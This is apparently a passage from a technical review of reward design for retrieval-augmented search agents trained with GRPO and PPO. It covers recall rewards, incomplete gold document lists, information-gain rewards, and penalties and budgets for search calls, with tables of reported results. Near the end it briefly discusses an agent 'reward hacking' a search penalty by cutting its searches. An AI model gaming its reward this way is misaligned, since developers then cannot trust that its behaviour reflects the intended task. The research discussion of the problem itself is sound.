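| MuSiQue | 0.254 (recall 53.8%) | 0.317 (60.5%) | 0.345 (61.9%) |
| HotpotQA | 0.298 (56.3%) | 0.441 (72.1%) | 0.483 (78.1%) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.338 (73.1%) | 0.475 (77.7%) | 0.519 (83.8%) |
| CofCA | 0.184 (38.2%) | 0.358 (46.4%) | 0.455 (49.7%) |

The relevant results are in the middle column, where the gains are large. Recall rose on every dataset. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA and CofCA, exact match rose by 14 and 17 points while recall rose by only 5 and 8, so the agent must also have become better at something other than finding documents. On MuSiQue, recall at eight attempts was 69.9% for both Search-R1 and the middle version. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it was slightly lower for the middle version (88.2% against 90.4%). The new training seems to have made the agent search well more consistently, without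 helping it find many documents that it couldn't already find within eight attempts.

The middle version differs from Search-R1 in its optimiser as well as its reward. GRPO limits how far one update can move the probability of a token, and Goel and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.32 so that unlikely tokens could gain more. They also capped the penalty from negative advantages. They mention a stronger incentive for varied output too, but their list of settings has the same value, 0.005, for both methods. These changes are meant to prevent the training collapses that the Search-R1 baseline was prone to. Their ablations vary the synthetic questions but not the reward, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the recall term.

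### Hit rewards from the same starting point

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward. They had little computing power and used 144 rollouts per update, compared with 3,072 in an earlier study. At that scale, a small model rarely retrieves any evidence and learns to answer from memory. A retrieval reward alone doesn't prevent this, because there is nothing to reward when no rollout searches well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward, based on the *Empirical Study*, for retrieving the answer document, and it ended up averaging 0.45 searches per question.

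Their remedy is to begin with 50 training steps on four questions, each with one correct rollout by a larger model. Every group contains that rollout and four of the model's own. Without this seeding the agent scored 0 on every dataset. From the seeded model they then trained several versions on HotpotQA, changing only the reward:

| Reward after seeding | 1.5B, average EM | 7B, average EM |
|---|---|---|
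| Final answer only | 16.5% | 36.0% |
| With lexical similarity (StepSearch) | 13.6% | |
| With answer document | 19.0% | |
| With coverage | 20.0% | 33.5% |
| With coverage and prefix continuation | 22.0% | 37.7% |

Prefix continuation applies when no rollout in a group earns the full reward. The program takes the best rollout, cuts it off after the last search that found a new gold document, and samples five new endings. If the best resulting rollout improves on the original, it replaces the worst one in the group. For the perfume question, D would keep both its searches and get five more tries at reading the Spears page.

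For the smaller model, the coverage reward raised exact match by 3.5 points and the share of HotpotQA questions with complete evidence from 18.5% to 27.4%. This is the cleanest evidence that retrieval credit can help. The evidence on how to define a hit is less clear. Coverage scored only one point higher than the answer-document reward, and on MuSiQue it scored lower (5.8% against 6.6%), even though MuSiQue has the longest chains and so the most bridge documents to credit. Three repeated runs of the full method averaged 20.0% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a one-point difference between single runs is very weak evidence that one definition is better.

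Lexical similarity did worse than no retrieval credit. Han and colleagues call it a noisy proxy for finding the evidence, which is consistent with this result. But on a newer 0.6-billion-parameter model, StepSearch did about as well as their own method, at 19.3% against 19.0%. StepSearch also scored higher than the answer-string reward in the results that each method's developers reported for 7-billion-parameter models, trained with far more rollouts, at about 36% against 34% on four shared datasets. Those training runs differ in other ways, so they don't prove that StepSearch is better, but they are a reason not to dismiss lexical similarity because of its result on one small model.

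The result for coverage reversed at 7 billion parameters, where coverage alone scored 2.5 points below the outcome reward and was lower on all six datasets. The method beat the outcome reward only when it also used prefix continuation, and then by 1.7 points. These are again single runs, but the training questions and the method were the same as for the smaller model.

### Better searches without better answers

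More complete retrieval raises accuracy only if the agent can use what it finds. Han and colleagues tested this on MuSiQue questions with three or four hops. On the three-hop questions, their 1.5-billion-parameter agent searched about 3.5 times and answered 3.2% correctly. The agent trained with the answer-document reward but without seeding searched 0.6 times and answered 4.0% correctly. When the researchers appended the answer-containing gold document to the first agent's context, its accuracy stayed at 3.2%. When they instead replaced a document from the agent's last hop with the gold document, accuracy rose to 8.2%. The surrounding text was evidently part of the problem, either because there was too much of it or because it was misleading.

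*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between searching and answering. It compared the outcome reward of Search-R1 with three methods that also assign credit to individual steps. GiGPO compares steps that different rollouts took from similar situations. IGPO rewards each turn for how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Tree-GRPO branches rollouts partway through and compares the branches. The outcome reward had the best average exact match in three of five combinations of model and tool format. None of these methods uses a list of gold documents, so this result is only indirect evidence on retrieval rewards.

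To study the searches themselves, Zhao and colleagues ran the trained agents on 2,000 further questions. At every search, they also gave the untrained model the same history and had it write the next query. They then measured how many of the supporting documents each query retrieved, and how many of its results the agent had already seen:

| | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
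| Exact match | 64.0% | 63.5% | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| Searches per question | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall per search, trained | 37.2% | 49.6% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Recall per search, untrained | 41.7% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Repeated results, trained | 4.2% | 10.5% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Repeated results, untrained | 7.9% | 7.6% | 36.0% | 8.7% |

GiGPO's searches found 12 points more of the evidence than the outcome-only agent's, but its answers were no better. Outcome-only training lowered recall per search below the untrained model's but roughly halved repetition. An agent that keeps finding different documents may still find as much evidence overall, even if each search finds less, which is another reason to compute recall over the whole rollout. The two agents with the most repetition, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, also show why a repeated document should earn nothing.

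### What could explain the conflict

The *Empirical Study* ignored bridge documents and S3-R1 credited them, but this difference in the definition of a hit is probably not the main cause. In the comparison by Han and colleagues, the answer-document reward also ignored bridge documents, and it still beat the outcome reward by 2.5 points. Crediting retrieval only in rollouts with wrong answers may matter more, but no experiment described here varies that rule on its own.

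The training method explains less of the conflict between these results than expected. Retrieval credit should have a stronger effect under GRPO, which magnifies small bonuses, than under PPO, but the one large effect, the loss of 4.9 points in the *Empirical Study*, came with PPO. The *Empirical Study* reports one figure per setting and no spread across random seeds, so a single bad run could account for the loss. Both of the 2026 experiments with gold documents used GRPO. If we compare only GRPO runs, some show no effect and others a positive one, which is easier to explain.

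Model size and question difficulty seem more promising, since both determine how often the outcome reward works unaided. The table below repeats the earlier rough estimate of how often five rollouts would all be wrong, using the exact match that each agent reached without retrieval credit on the dataset it trained on. (For the *Empirical Study*, the table uses HotpotQA. The shares for Natural Questions, its other training set, are lower still.)

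| Experiment | EM without retrieval credit | All five wrong | Change in EM with retrieval credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 1.5B | 20.8% | 31% | +3.5 points |
| Goel and colleagues, 7B | 25.4% | 23% | +6 to +17 points, with a new optimiser |
| Han and colleagues, 7B | 33.4% | 13% | −2.5 points |
| *Empirical Study*, 3B, GRPO | 37.2% | 10% | +0.3 points |
| *Empirical Study*, 7B, GRPO | 41.2% | 7% | −1.0 points |

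Retrieval credit helped where the agent often failed on all its attempts, and had no effect or did some harm where it usually had a success to learn from. We would expect this from the arithmetic of GRPO. Model size alone can't explain the pattern, because Goel and colleagues saw the largest gains with a 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained on much harder questions. However, the pattern is based on only five rows.

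Jayadas and colleagues found that token F1 beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points at the three seeds, which fits the same pattern, although they tested no retrieval term. If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last at all three seeds with a probability of (1/3)³, or about 4%. In the rollouts they inspected, the agent's most common remaining failure was not identifying the bridge entity. None of their answer-based rewards fixed this failure, which is the one that credit for bridge documents is aimed at.

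Their results also suggest that the benefit of denser rewards may shrink with longer training. The exact-match run at the third seed rose from 24.9% at step 180 to 31.8% when training ended at about step 310, slightly above the 30.9% for F1 with a formatting floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match agent was the most accurate of the three, so its larger share of unfinished rollouts affected its overall accuracy considerably.

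The experiments also differ in their document collections. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which Search-R1 and many later studies use, lacks 295,331 supporting documents for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, the agent could not have retrieved the full evidence. The outcome-trained agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory in most cases. Adding the missing documents before training raised exact match by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods. Goel and colleagues' agent searched a collection built from the documents that MuSiQue refers to, so it could in principle earn full recall on every original training question.

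These results make it plausible that recall is a useful reward for weak models and hard questions, but the largest reported gains come from S3-R1, which also used a new optimiser. The missing comparison is a run with S3-R1's optimiser and training questions, but with exact match as the only reward.

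## What happens when the gold list is incomplete

Any reward based on gold documents assumes that the gold list contains every useful document. A list is incomplete when it omits a document that supports the answer or a step towards it. The gold list for the perfume question contains two Wikipedia articles, one on Curious and one on Britney Spears. But a shop's page for the perfume also names the singer, and many biographies give her birthplace. An agent that works from those pages can search well, answer correctly and still have a recall of 0.

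### Where the gaps come from

Researchers in information retrieval call such documents false negatives, and *ARHN* (2026) attributes them to incomplete annotation and pooling bias. Pooling is the standard way to build a test collection. Because nobody can read millions of documents for every query, assessors judge only a pool of the top results from several search systems, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant. The labels are therefore biased towards documents that those systems could find, and a newer system gets no credit for finding other relevant ones.

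MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries that many developers use to train retrievers, has far fewer labels per query. According to *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021), 94% of its nearly 7,000 development queries have only one known relevant passage, and none has more than four. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* that an assessor saw a few passages from one baseline system and picked the relevant ones. The labelled passage isn't necessarily the best one. Preference judgments in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* indicate that searchers would choose a modern ranker's top result over the labelled passage more often than the reverse.

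Multi-hop datasets are incomplete in a different way, because they usually record only one path to the answer. Annotators wrote each HotpotQA question from a given pair of paragraphs, and 2WikiMultiHopQA generates each question from a chain of facts. Neither procedure includes a search for other paragraphs that would support the answer equally well. A complete list isn't possible on the open web, because sites copy facts from one another and new pages appear after the annotators finish.

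### How many labels are missing

Thakur and colleagues measured this in data for training retrievers. Such data pairs each question with gold passages and with "hard negatives", unlabelled passages that resemble the question and that the retriever learns to rank low. GPT-4o-mini looked for hard negatives that were in fact relevant, and GPT-4o checked the questions that it flagged. The table gives the share of questions with at least one false negative:

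| Dataset | Questions | Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | Confirmed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 485,823 | 81% | 67% |
| Natural Questions | 58,568 | 55% | 33% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 29,096 | 27% | 12% |
| HotpotQA | 84,516 | 13% | 6% |

(These percentages come from the paper's counts. Its text gives a maximum of 56% for MS MARCO.)

The true rates may be higher, because the judges assessed only the mined passages, not the whole collection. They may be lower if GPT-4o marks too many passages as relevant. On 670 pairs that people also judged, GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 10 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. Hard negatives are still a sensible place to look for passages missing from the gold list, because an agent is likely to retrieve passages that resemble the question.

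### A correct answer that ties with a wrong one

For example, a new rollout E answers "McComb, Mississippi" from the shop's page and a biography, and is scored with the reward R = (EM + recall)/2 from the previous section. Its group also contains three of the earlier rollouts: D, which retrieved both gold articles but answered wrongly; C, which found only the perfume article; and A, which never searched.

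| Rollout | Answer | Listed recall | R | Advantage | Advantage if the list were complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | right | 0 | 0.5 | +0.90 | +1.52 |
| D | wrong | 1 | 0.5 | +0.90 | +0.17 |
| C | wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.30 | −0.51 |
| A | wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.51 | −1.18 |

In the last column, E gets credit for both its pages and earns 1. With the incomplete list, E and D earn the same, so training reinforces D's wrong answer as much as E's right one. The effect is worse if the group consists of E, D and two rollouts that answered correctly from the gold articles. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, so E gets an advantage of −1 and the model becomes less likely to repeat a well-researched correct answer.

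In these examples, E only fails to earn a bonus. Some rewards also subtract something for every unlisted document. The F1-type reward from the previous section does this implicitly, because each unlisted document lowers precision.

Penalizing unlisted pages is worse than withholding a bonus for them, because it makes reading a good unlisted page less valuable than reading nothing. Suppose two rollouts answer wrongly, but one read two useful unlisted pages and the other never searched. If unlisted pages earn nothing, the two tie. If each subtracts 0.05, the rewards are −0.10 and 0, and in a group of just these two, GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1, which trains the model not to search. The penalty also grows with every unlisted page, so thorough rollouts lose the most, while withholding a bonus lowers the reward by at most the size of the bonus.

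### Why the damage may be small

HotpotQA, the dataset most often used to train search agents, had the lowest rate of missing labels in the table above, at 6%. This makes sense because it draws on Wikipedia, which has one article per subject, so few documents repeat the same fact. Natural Questions also draws on Wikipedia, but its rate was 33%. It had about 98 mined passages per question, compared with 20 for HotpotQA, which may explain part of the difference. The table does not include MuSiQue, the dataset on which recall rewards had their largest reported success.

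GRPO also cancels errors that all the rollouts share. If every rollout in the group reads the same unlisted page and loses 0.25 for it, the mean falls by 0.25 too, and the advantages don't change. This partly holds for the opposite gap that Zhao and colleagues found, where the gold list includes documents that the corpus lacks. Every rollout's maximum recall is then lower, so recall counts for less relative to the answer, but it still ranks the rollouts correctly by the evidence they found.

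The errors don't cancel when rollouts take different routes, as D and E did. They also don't average out over many questions if the gold lists share the same bias. An agent trained on the live web with gold lists drawn from Wikipedia would presumably learn to prefer Wikipedia, even for questions that other sites answer better. So the objection is fairly convincing for HotpotQA in a fixed corpus, but relying on it for web research would be risky.

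### Neutral labels

The most modest repair is to stop penalising documents whose status is doubtful. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDS*, did this for an agent that first sees a short preview of each search result and then chooses which pages to open in full. For HotpotQA, a page counts as positive if its title is on the gold list, as neutral if it contains the answer but isn't on the list, and otherwise as negative. In addition to 1 for an exact match, the agent gets

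- +0.15 for each positive page it opens, the first time only,
- −0.05 for each negative page it opens,
- −0.15 for each positive page that it saw in a preview but never opened, if the final answer is wrong.

The program limits the total of these terms to between −0.6 and +0.6. The last term doesn't apply to correct answers, so an agent that reaches the answer another way isn't penalized for ignoring the gold pages.

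Rollout E opens the biography, which is neutral because it contains "McComb", and the shop's page, which is negative because it doesn't. E earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and rollout D earns 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. They no longer tie, mainly because the bonuses are small compared with the reward for the answer. But E still loses 0.05 for opening the shop's page, a bridge document it needed.

Liu and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one, then trained it with PPO on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Average exact match rose from 37.1% to 39.3%, with mixed results across datasets. On HotpotQA, the share of visible positive pages that the agent opened rose from 42% to 88%. Exact match rose little compared with the share of positive pages opened, but that share was bound to rise because it is measured with the same labels as the reward. No ablation isolates the effect of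 the neutral label.

The retriever experiments by Thakur and colleagues are the nearest substitute. They compared three treatments of the false negatives: leave them in as negatives, drop them, or relabel them as gold passages. The scores are the average NDCG@10 on seven datasets that the retrievers had not seen in training:

| Retriever | Left as negatives | Dropped | Relabelled as gold |
|---|---|---|---|
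| E5 (110 million parameters) | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.445 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.441 | 0.433 | 0.454 |

Dropping the false negatives, which corresponds to giving them a neutral label, helped one retriever slightly and hurt the other. Most of the benefit came from giving those passages credit. This may not carry over to agents, which, unlike retrievers, can respond to a penalty by searching less. But it suggests that a neutral label recovers only part of what is lost when the gold list is incomplete.

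### Checking what a page states

To credit unlisted documents, a program has to check their content. A judge model can check whether any retrieved text supports the fact that Curious is a Britney Spears perfume, or a program can search the text for her name, as QREF does with its expected entities. The shop's page then gets the same credit as the Wikipedia article.

This approach replaces the list of documents with a list of facts, which can also be incomplete if another chain of facts leads to the answer. The results depend on the judge too. GPT-4o confirmed only 42% of the HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, so a designer who used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training would have given credit for many passages that GPT-4o rejects.

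### Answerable sub-questions

Other rewards use no gold list at all. Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, prompt the agent to split a complex question into sub-questions and score how "answerable" each one is. Answerability is the average cosine similarity between the embedding of the sub-question and the embeddings of the top three documents it retrieves. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.) A decomposition score favours sub-questions that together cover the original question but don't overlap. The full reward is

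r = EM + β × (1 − EM) × ½ (answerability + decomposition) + format bonus,

where β changes during training and is larger while the model is doing badly. If β is 0.5, a wrong answer with an answerability of 0.8 and a decomposition score of 0.6 earns 0.35 plus the format bonus. Rollout E gets the full 1 for its answer whatever pages it used, so it can't tie with D while β is below 1.

However, similarity is a weak test of support. A page about another singer's perfume would raise the score, as it would with StepSearch's lexical similarity. Petcu and colleagues also point out that the signal depends on the retriever's quality, which training doesn't improve.

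The researchers mainly compare SubSearch with Search-R1, but they also trained a variant that decomposes questions without intermediate rewards, which more closely tests what those rewards add. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the average exact match over seven datasets was 32.2% for this variant and 36.7% for SubSearch. The score rose from 30.2% to 36.2% on HotpotQA, but only from 9.9% to 10.1% on MuSiQue, which has longer chains. Two results make the gain less certain. In a separate ablation, the intermediate rewards harmed performance on Natural Questions, although SubSearch beat the decomposition-only variant by 6 points on that dataset. With an instruction-tuned version of the model, SubSearch averaged 30.3% and Search-R1 averaged 33.6%.

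### Gains in the probability of the answer

IGPO, which *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* introduced, uses the agent's own model to measure progress. After each turn, the program calculates the probability p that the model would give the reference answer at that point, adjusted for the answer's length. The reward for turn t is the increase,

gain = pₜ − pₜ₋₁,

and the last turn receives the outcome reward. Suppose the probability of "McComb, Mississippi" is 0.10 at the start, 0.15 after a page that names Spears and 0.70 after a page with her birthplace. The two searches earn 0.05 and 0.55, and it makes no difference whether the pages are on anyone's list.

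The method still needs the reference answer, and it measures the change in the probability the model assigns to that answer, not the quality of the evidence. If the model already assigns a high probability to Spears's correct birthplace, finding the right page adds little reward. The bridge document also receives very little reward here, because it becomes useful only after the second search. Zhao and colleagues' version uses the change in log-probability, which narrows the gap between the two searches, with gains of 0.41 and 1.54 in this example. *LOTAPO* (2026) instead waits until the end of the rollout, deletes one search and its results, and measures how far the likelihood of the answer falls. Deleting the bridge page may still barely lower that likelihood if the page with the birthplace stays in the context.

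IGPO performed poorly on weaker models in the controlled comparison by Zhao and colleagues. In the table, "tool format" means the markup the model uses to write its search calls.

| Model and tool format | EM, outcome only | EM, IGPO | Searches, outcome only | Searches, IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | 49.5% | 49.1% | 1.72 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4% | 42.9% | 2.13 | 1.92 |
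| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | 45.2% | 33.8% | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6% | 38.1% | 2.11 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | 45.5% | 29.7% | 1.99 | 1.00 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak model's probabilities are too noisy to guide training. They attribute the extra searches in the first row to each turn having its own gain, which dominates the update when the answer is wrong. In the last row, the agent searched only once per question. One search was enough for PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, where the agent scored 43.3% against 41.3% with the outcome reward, but on MuSiQue it scored 6.9% against 25.2%.

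A finding in *IG-Search* (2026) may help explain the single searches. The paper measures how much more confident the model is in the answer given the retrieved documents than given random ones. From the first training iteration, the average gain was largest for the first search, smaller for the second and smaller again for the third. If the algorithm compares all turns with one common average, later searches tend to fall below it and become less likely. *A²TGPO* (2026) avoids this by comparing second searches only with other second searches on the same question, and reports consistent improvements over its baselines with three models. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) also reports more success with a reward of this type, which raised the average exact match of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 11.8% relative to PPO. So the idea may be sound even though IGPO's version is fragile.

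### Masking the evidence

An agent can also raise the probability of the answer from memory and search only to confirm it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, therefore ask whether the retrieved text changed what the agent did next. Their method, CIPO, takes the agent's next block of reasoning and its next query, m tokens in all, and calculates

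score = (1/m) × [log P(next action, evidence visible) − log P(next action, evidence masked)].

To mask the evidence, the program blocks attention from the model's new tokens to the passages just retrieved and leaves the rest of the context visible. Suppose the agent reads the shop's page and then searches for Spears's birthplace. If the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the page visible and −1.5 without it, the score is 0.7. If the agent had instead searched for Beyoncé's birthplace because it assumed from the start that she was the singer, the page would have made little difference and the score would be near 0. This part of the reward needs neither a gold list nor a reference answer, and it added less than 5% to the time per training step for the 7-billion-parameter model.

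The score measures whether the agent depends on a page, not whether the page is any good. An agent that believes a misleading page scores as well as one that follows a reliable page. The effect is visible in the ablation for the 7-billion-parameter model, which also measured how often the agents used evidence that supports the answer and evidence that is irrelevant:

| Reward | Average F1 | Use of supporting evidence | Use of irrelevant evidence |
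|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.372 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| Evidence score only | 0.430 | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Both | 0.504 | 60.7% | 9.1% |

Rewarding only the evidence score more than doubled the use of both kinds of evidence. Adding the outcome reward brought the use of irrelevant evidence below its original level, presumably because believing misleading pages leads to wrong answers.

Surprisingly, a reward computed without checking the answer beats one that checks it, but a low baseline may explain this. Elsewhere in the same paper, Guo and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.429 for ordinary GRPO with the same model. Compared with that figure, training on the evidence score alone only matches outcome training, and the combined reward gains 7.5 points instead of 13.2.

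## Penalties and budgets for search calls

A retrieval reward is based on what an agent finds and usually includes no penalty for searching. But searches cost money. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Any Budget*, price a query to Google's search service at half a cent, which would buy about 50,000 tokens of output from a 7-billion-parameter model. Some designers therefore subtract a penalty for each call or limit the number of calls. However, an agent can make fewer calls either by not repeating searches or by not checking its answer, and the reward may treat both the same.

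### Over-search and under-search

An agent over-searches when it searches without needing further evidence, and under-searches when it answers before it has enough. Both can happen at the level of the whole question or of a single step:

| | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | searches although the model could answer from memory | answers from memory although the model doesn't know |
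| Single step | searches again with enough evidence in hand | stops before the evidence is sufficient |

In the perfume example, rollout A under-searched at the question level because it guessed "Houston" without searching. Rollout C under-searched at the step level because it found the singer's name but didn't look up her birthplace. A model that reliably knew both facts would not have needed to search.

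What counts as over-search changes as the model learns. In *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A list of questions that need a search, drawn up before training, would have been out of date by step 300.

They also found that outcome-only training leads to a lot of over-search. Rollouts without any search had almost disappeared by step 50, and the share of searches that came after the agent already had sufficient evidence eventually approached 50%. An outcome reward has no reason to prevent this, since an extra search might help and costs nothing. (On very hard questions, where searching rarely leads to a correct answer, outcome-only training can reduce tool use instead.)

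### The effect of a charge

Suppose an agent answers 40% of questions correctly without searching, 62% after one search, 70% after two and 72% after three. With a charge of c per call, k searches earn on average

accuracy after k searches − c × k.

| Charge per call | No search | One | Two | Three | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | three |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | two |
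| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.42 | one |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 | none |

An extra search is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by more than the penalty for making it. The three searches here raise accuracy by 0.22, 0.08 and 0.02. The right penalty depends on how much a correct answer is worth. If a query costs half a cent, a penalty of 0.05 per search implies that a correct answer is worth ten cents.

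Hit rewards encourage more searching. Take the reward R = (EM + recall)/2, and suppose the third search raises EM by 0.02 and recall by 0.10 on average. That search adds 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 to the reward, so it is worth making even with a penalty of 0.05. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to stop, since a failed search doesn't lower recall.

### Flat penalties

The table above describes a flat penalty, which subtracts the same amount c for every call on every question. Under GRPO, even a small penalty, like a small bonus, can determine the advantages. Suppose four rollouts all answer wrongly after 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches. Their rewards are 0, −c, −2c and −3c, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whatever the value of c. The model therefore learns to search less on questions it can't yet answer.

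Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for search calls. The number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy stayed below that of outcome-only training, and the training run collapsed at around step 250. They call this reward hacking, but the term seems a little inaccurate because the reward favored fewer searches.

A training algorithm can also penalize search calls indirectly. GiGPO, one of the step-level methods in the earlier comparison by Zhao and colleagues, has no explicit term for calls in its reward, but it discounts each step's reward according to how far the step is from the end of the rollout. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a search receives a reward of 0.9 if the correct answer comes one step later and 0.73 if it comes three steps later. Zhao and colleagues think this is why GiGPO's agents searched so little.

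### Charging only correct answers

One remedy is to make efficiency count only when the answer is right:

r = correct × (1 − c × calls).

If all four rollouts in a group are wrong, they now all earn 0 however often they searched, so the penalty no longer discourages searching in that group. The average penalty is also smaller, because it applies only when the agent succeeds. In the example above, a penalty of 0.10 now slightly favours two searches over one (0.560 against 0.558), and a penalty of 0.25 favours one search, where the flat penalty favoured not searching.

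Sun and colleagues report that an earlier method, OTC-PO, also uses the reward to discourage redundant calls. They adopt its measure of efficiency, tool productivity, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of searches. On its own, this would be a poor target because it has no upper limit for an agent that almost never searches. In the example, productivity is 0.62 with one search per question and 0.24 with three.

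Applying the penalty only to correct answers leaves two problems. A lucky guess without a search earns the highest reward. And if all four rollouts are correct, the size of the penalty again cancels out of the advantage, so the rollout with three searches gets an advantage of −1.34 even though its answer is correct.

### Penalties that depend on need

SAAS, the method of Tang and colleagues, tries to find out whether the current model needs to search. For each training question it samples four rollouts with the search engine switched off and four with it switched on. It then assigns one of three labels:

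- **No search needed**, if at least two of the four rollouts without search are correct. Each call costs 0.05.
- **Search needed**, if none of those four is correct but at least one rollout with search is. Only calls beyond N_min cost 0.05 each, where N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout with search.
- **Undetermined** otherwise. Calls are free.

The full reward is token F1, minus this penalty if F1 is 1. GRPO normalises the two sets of four separately. Training uses F1 alone until validation scores stop improving, so that the agent learns to use the search engine before the penalty is added.

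Four rollouts give only a rough estimate of whether a question needs search. A question that the model answers correctly from memory 40% of the time has a 52% chance of being labeled "no search needed", although in the running example one search would raise its accuracy to 62%. With a penalty of 0.05, searching still increases the average reward. But in any group where all four rollouts with search are correct, the penalty alone determines the advantages.

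The comparison with outcome-only GRPO covers seven datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge of accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, outcome only | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

SAAS removed between 43% and 67% of the searches and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. That is a good trade for many uses, though the paper slightly overstates the result when it claims that accuracy was preserved.

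In ablations on the 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 45.8% with 1.13 searches per question. Accuracy fell to 40.9%, with 0.95 searches, when the penalty applied from the beginning, and to 42.8%, with 1.07 searches, when the labels came from the untrained model and never changed. The agents searched almost equally often, so their accuracy presumably differed by up to five points because they dropped different searches.

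### Budgets

A budget sets how many searches the agent may make, so the developer can choose between fewer searches and higher accuracy after training. Sun and colleagues trained an agent, AnySearch, with budgets of one to five searches. For the first 100 steps, the prompt included a running count of the remaining searches and instructions to weigh each search. For the next 400 steps, the prompt gave only the total, and training put more weight on the budgets at which the agent did worst.

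Leaving aside small terms for format and length, the reward is

r = 0.5 × correct + γ × saving × rank.

Saving and rank are both 0 for a wrong answer. For a correct answer, saving is the unused share of the budget, and rank falls linearly from 1 for the correct rollout with the fewest searches to 0 for the one with the most. The weight γ is 0.3 times the share of correct rollouts in the group, so efficiency counts for less on questions that the agent often gets wrong.

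Consider a budget of five and a group of five rollouts, three of them correct. Then γ is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18:

| Searches | Answer | Saving | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 1 | 0.644 | +1.06 |
| 2 | right | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.572 | +0.81 |
| 4 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0.500 | +0.55 |
| any | wrong (two rollouts) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.21 |

All the correct rollouts still have positive advantages. But if all five were correct, with 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 searches, the one with 4 searches would get −1.26, a slightly larger penalty than a wrong answer gets in the table. Normalisation cancels γ when all the rollouts are correct or only one is, so the adaptive weight matters only for groups in between.

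Sun and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-4B on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The searches per question in this table follow from dividing accuracy by tool productivity:

| Efficiency weight | Exact match | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, up to 0.3 | 37.5% | 1.10 |
| Fixed at 0.15 | 36.6% | 1.10 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 35.4% | 1.08 |
| None | 34.8% | 1.54 |

Here the efficiency reward reduced the number of searches and also raised accuracy, unlike in the SAAS experiments. Sun and colleagues attribute this to better choices about when to search. Fewer searches also bring in fewer distracting passages, which may help. But the result comes from one model on one dataset, and the adaptive weight gained less than a point over a fixed weight of 0.15.

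They also looked for questions that AnySearch got wrong because it stopped searching too early. AnySearch was wrong and the version without an efficiency reward was right on 77 questions, and AnySearch had searches left on 41 of these. AnySearch was right and the other version was wrong on 417 questions. The two agents differed in correctness on about 4% of the test set, which is surprisingly little for separately trained models.

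With the 7-billion-parameter model and a budget of five search calls, AnySearch averaged 43.1% on seven datasets, against 39.7% for Search-R1. On Bamboogle, a multi-hop set of 125 questions, its accuracy rose from about 38% with a budget of three to 40% with five and 42% with eight, although it had never trained with more than five. The gain from five to eight amounts to two or three more correct answers.

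### Paying for extra searches

Other designers reward further searching because they worry that agents give up too soon. One example is ReZero, cited by Tang and colleagues, whose subtitle refers to improving search "by trying one-more-time". An agent could easily collect a bonus for every extra call by making pointless queries, so such a bonus needs a condition. For example, it could apply only to questions that no rollout answered correctly without searching. SAAS's "search needed" label would identify suitable questions, although SAAS itself only removes part of the search penalty for them.

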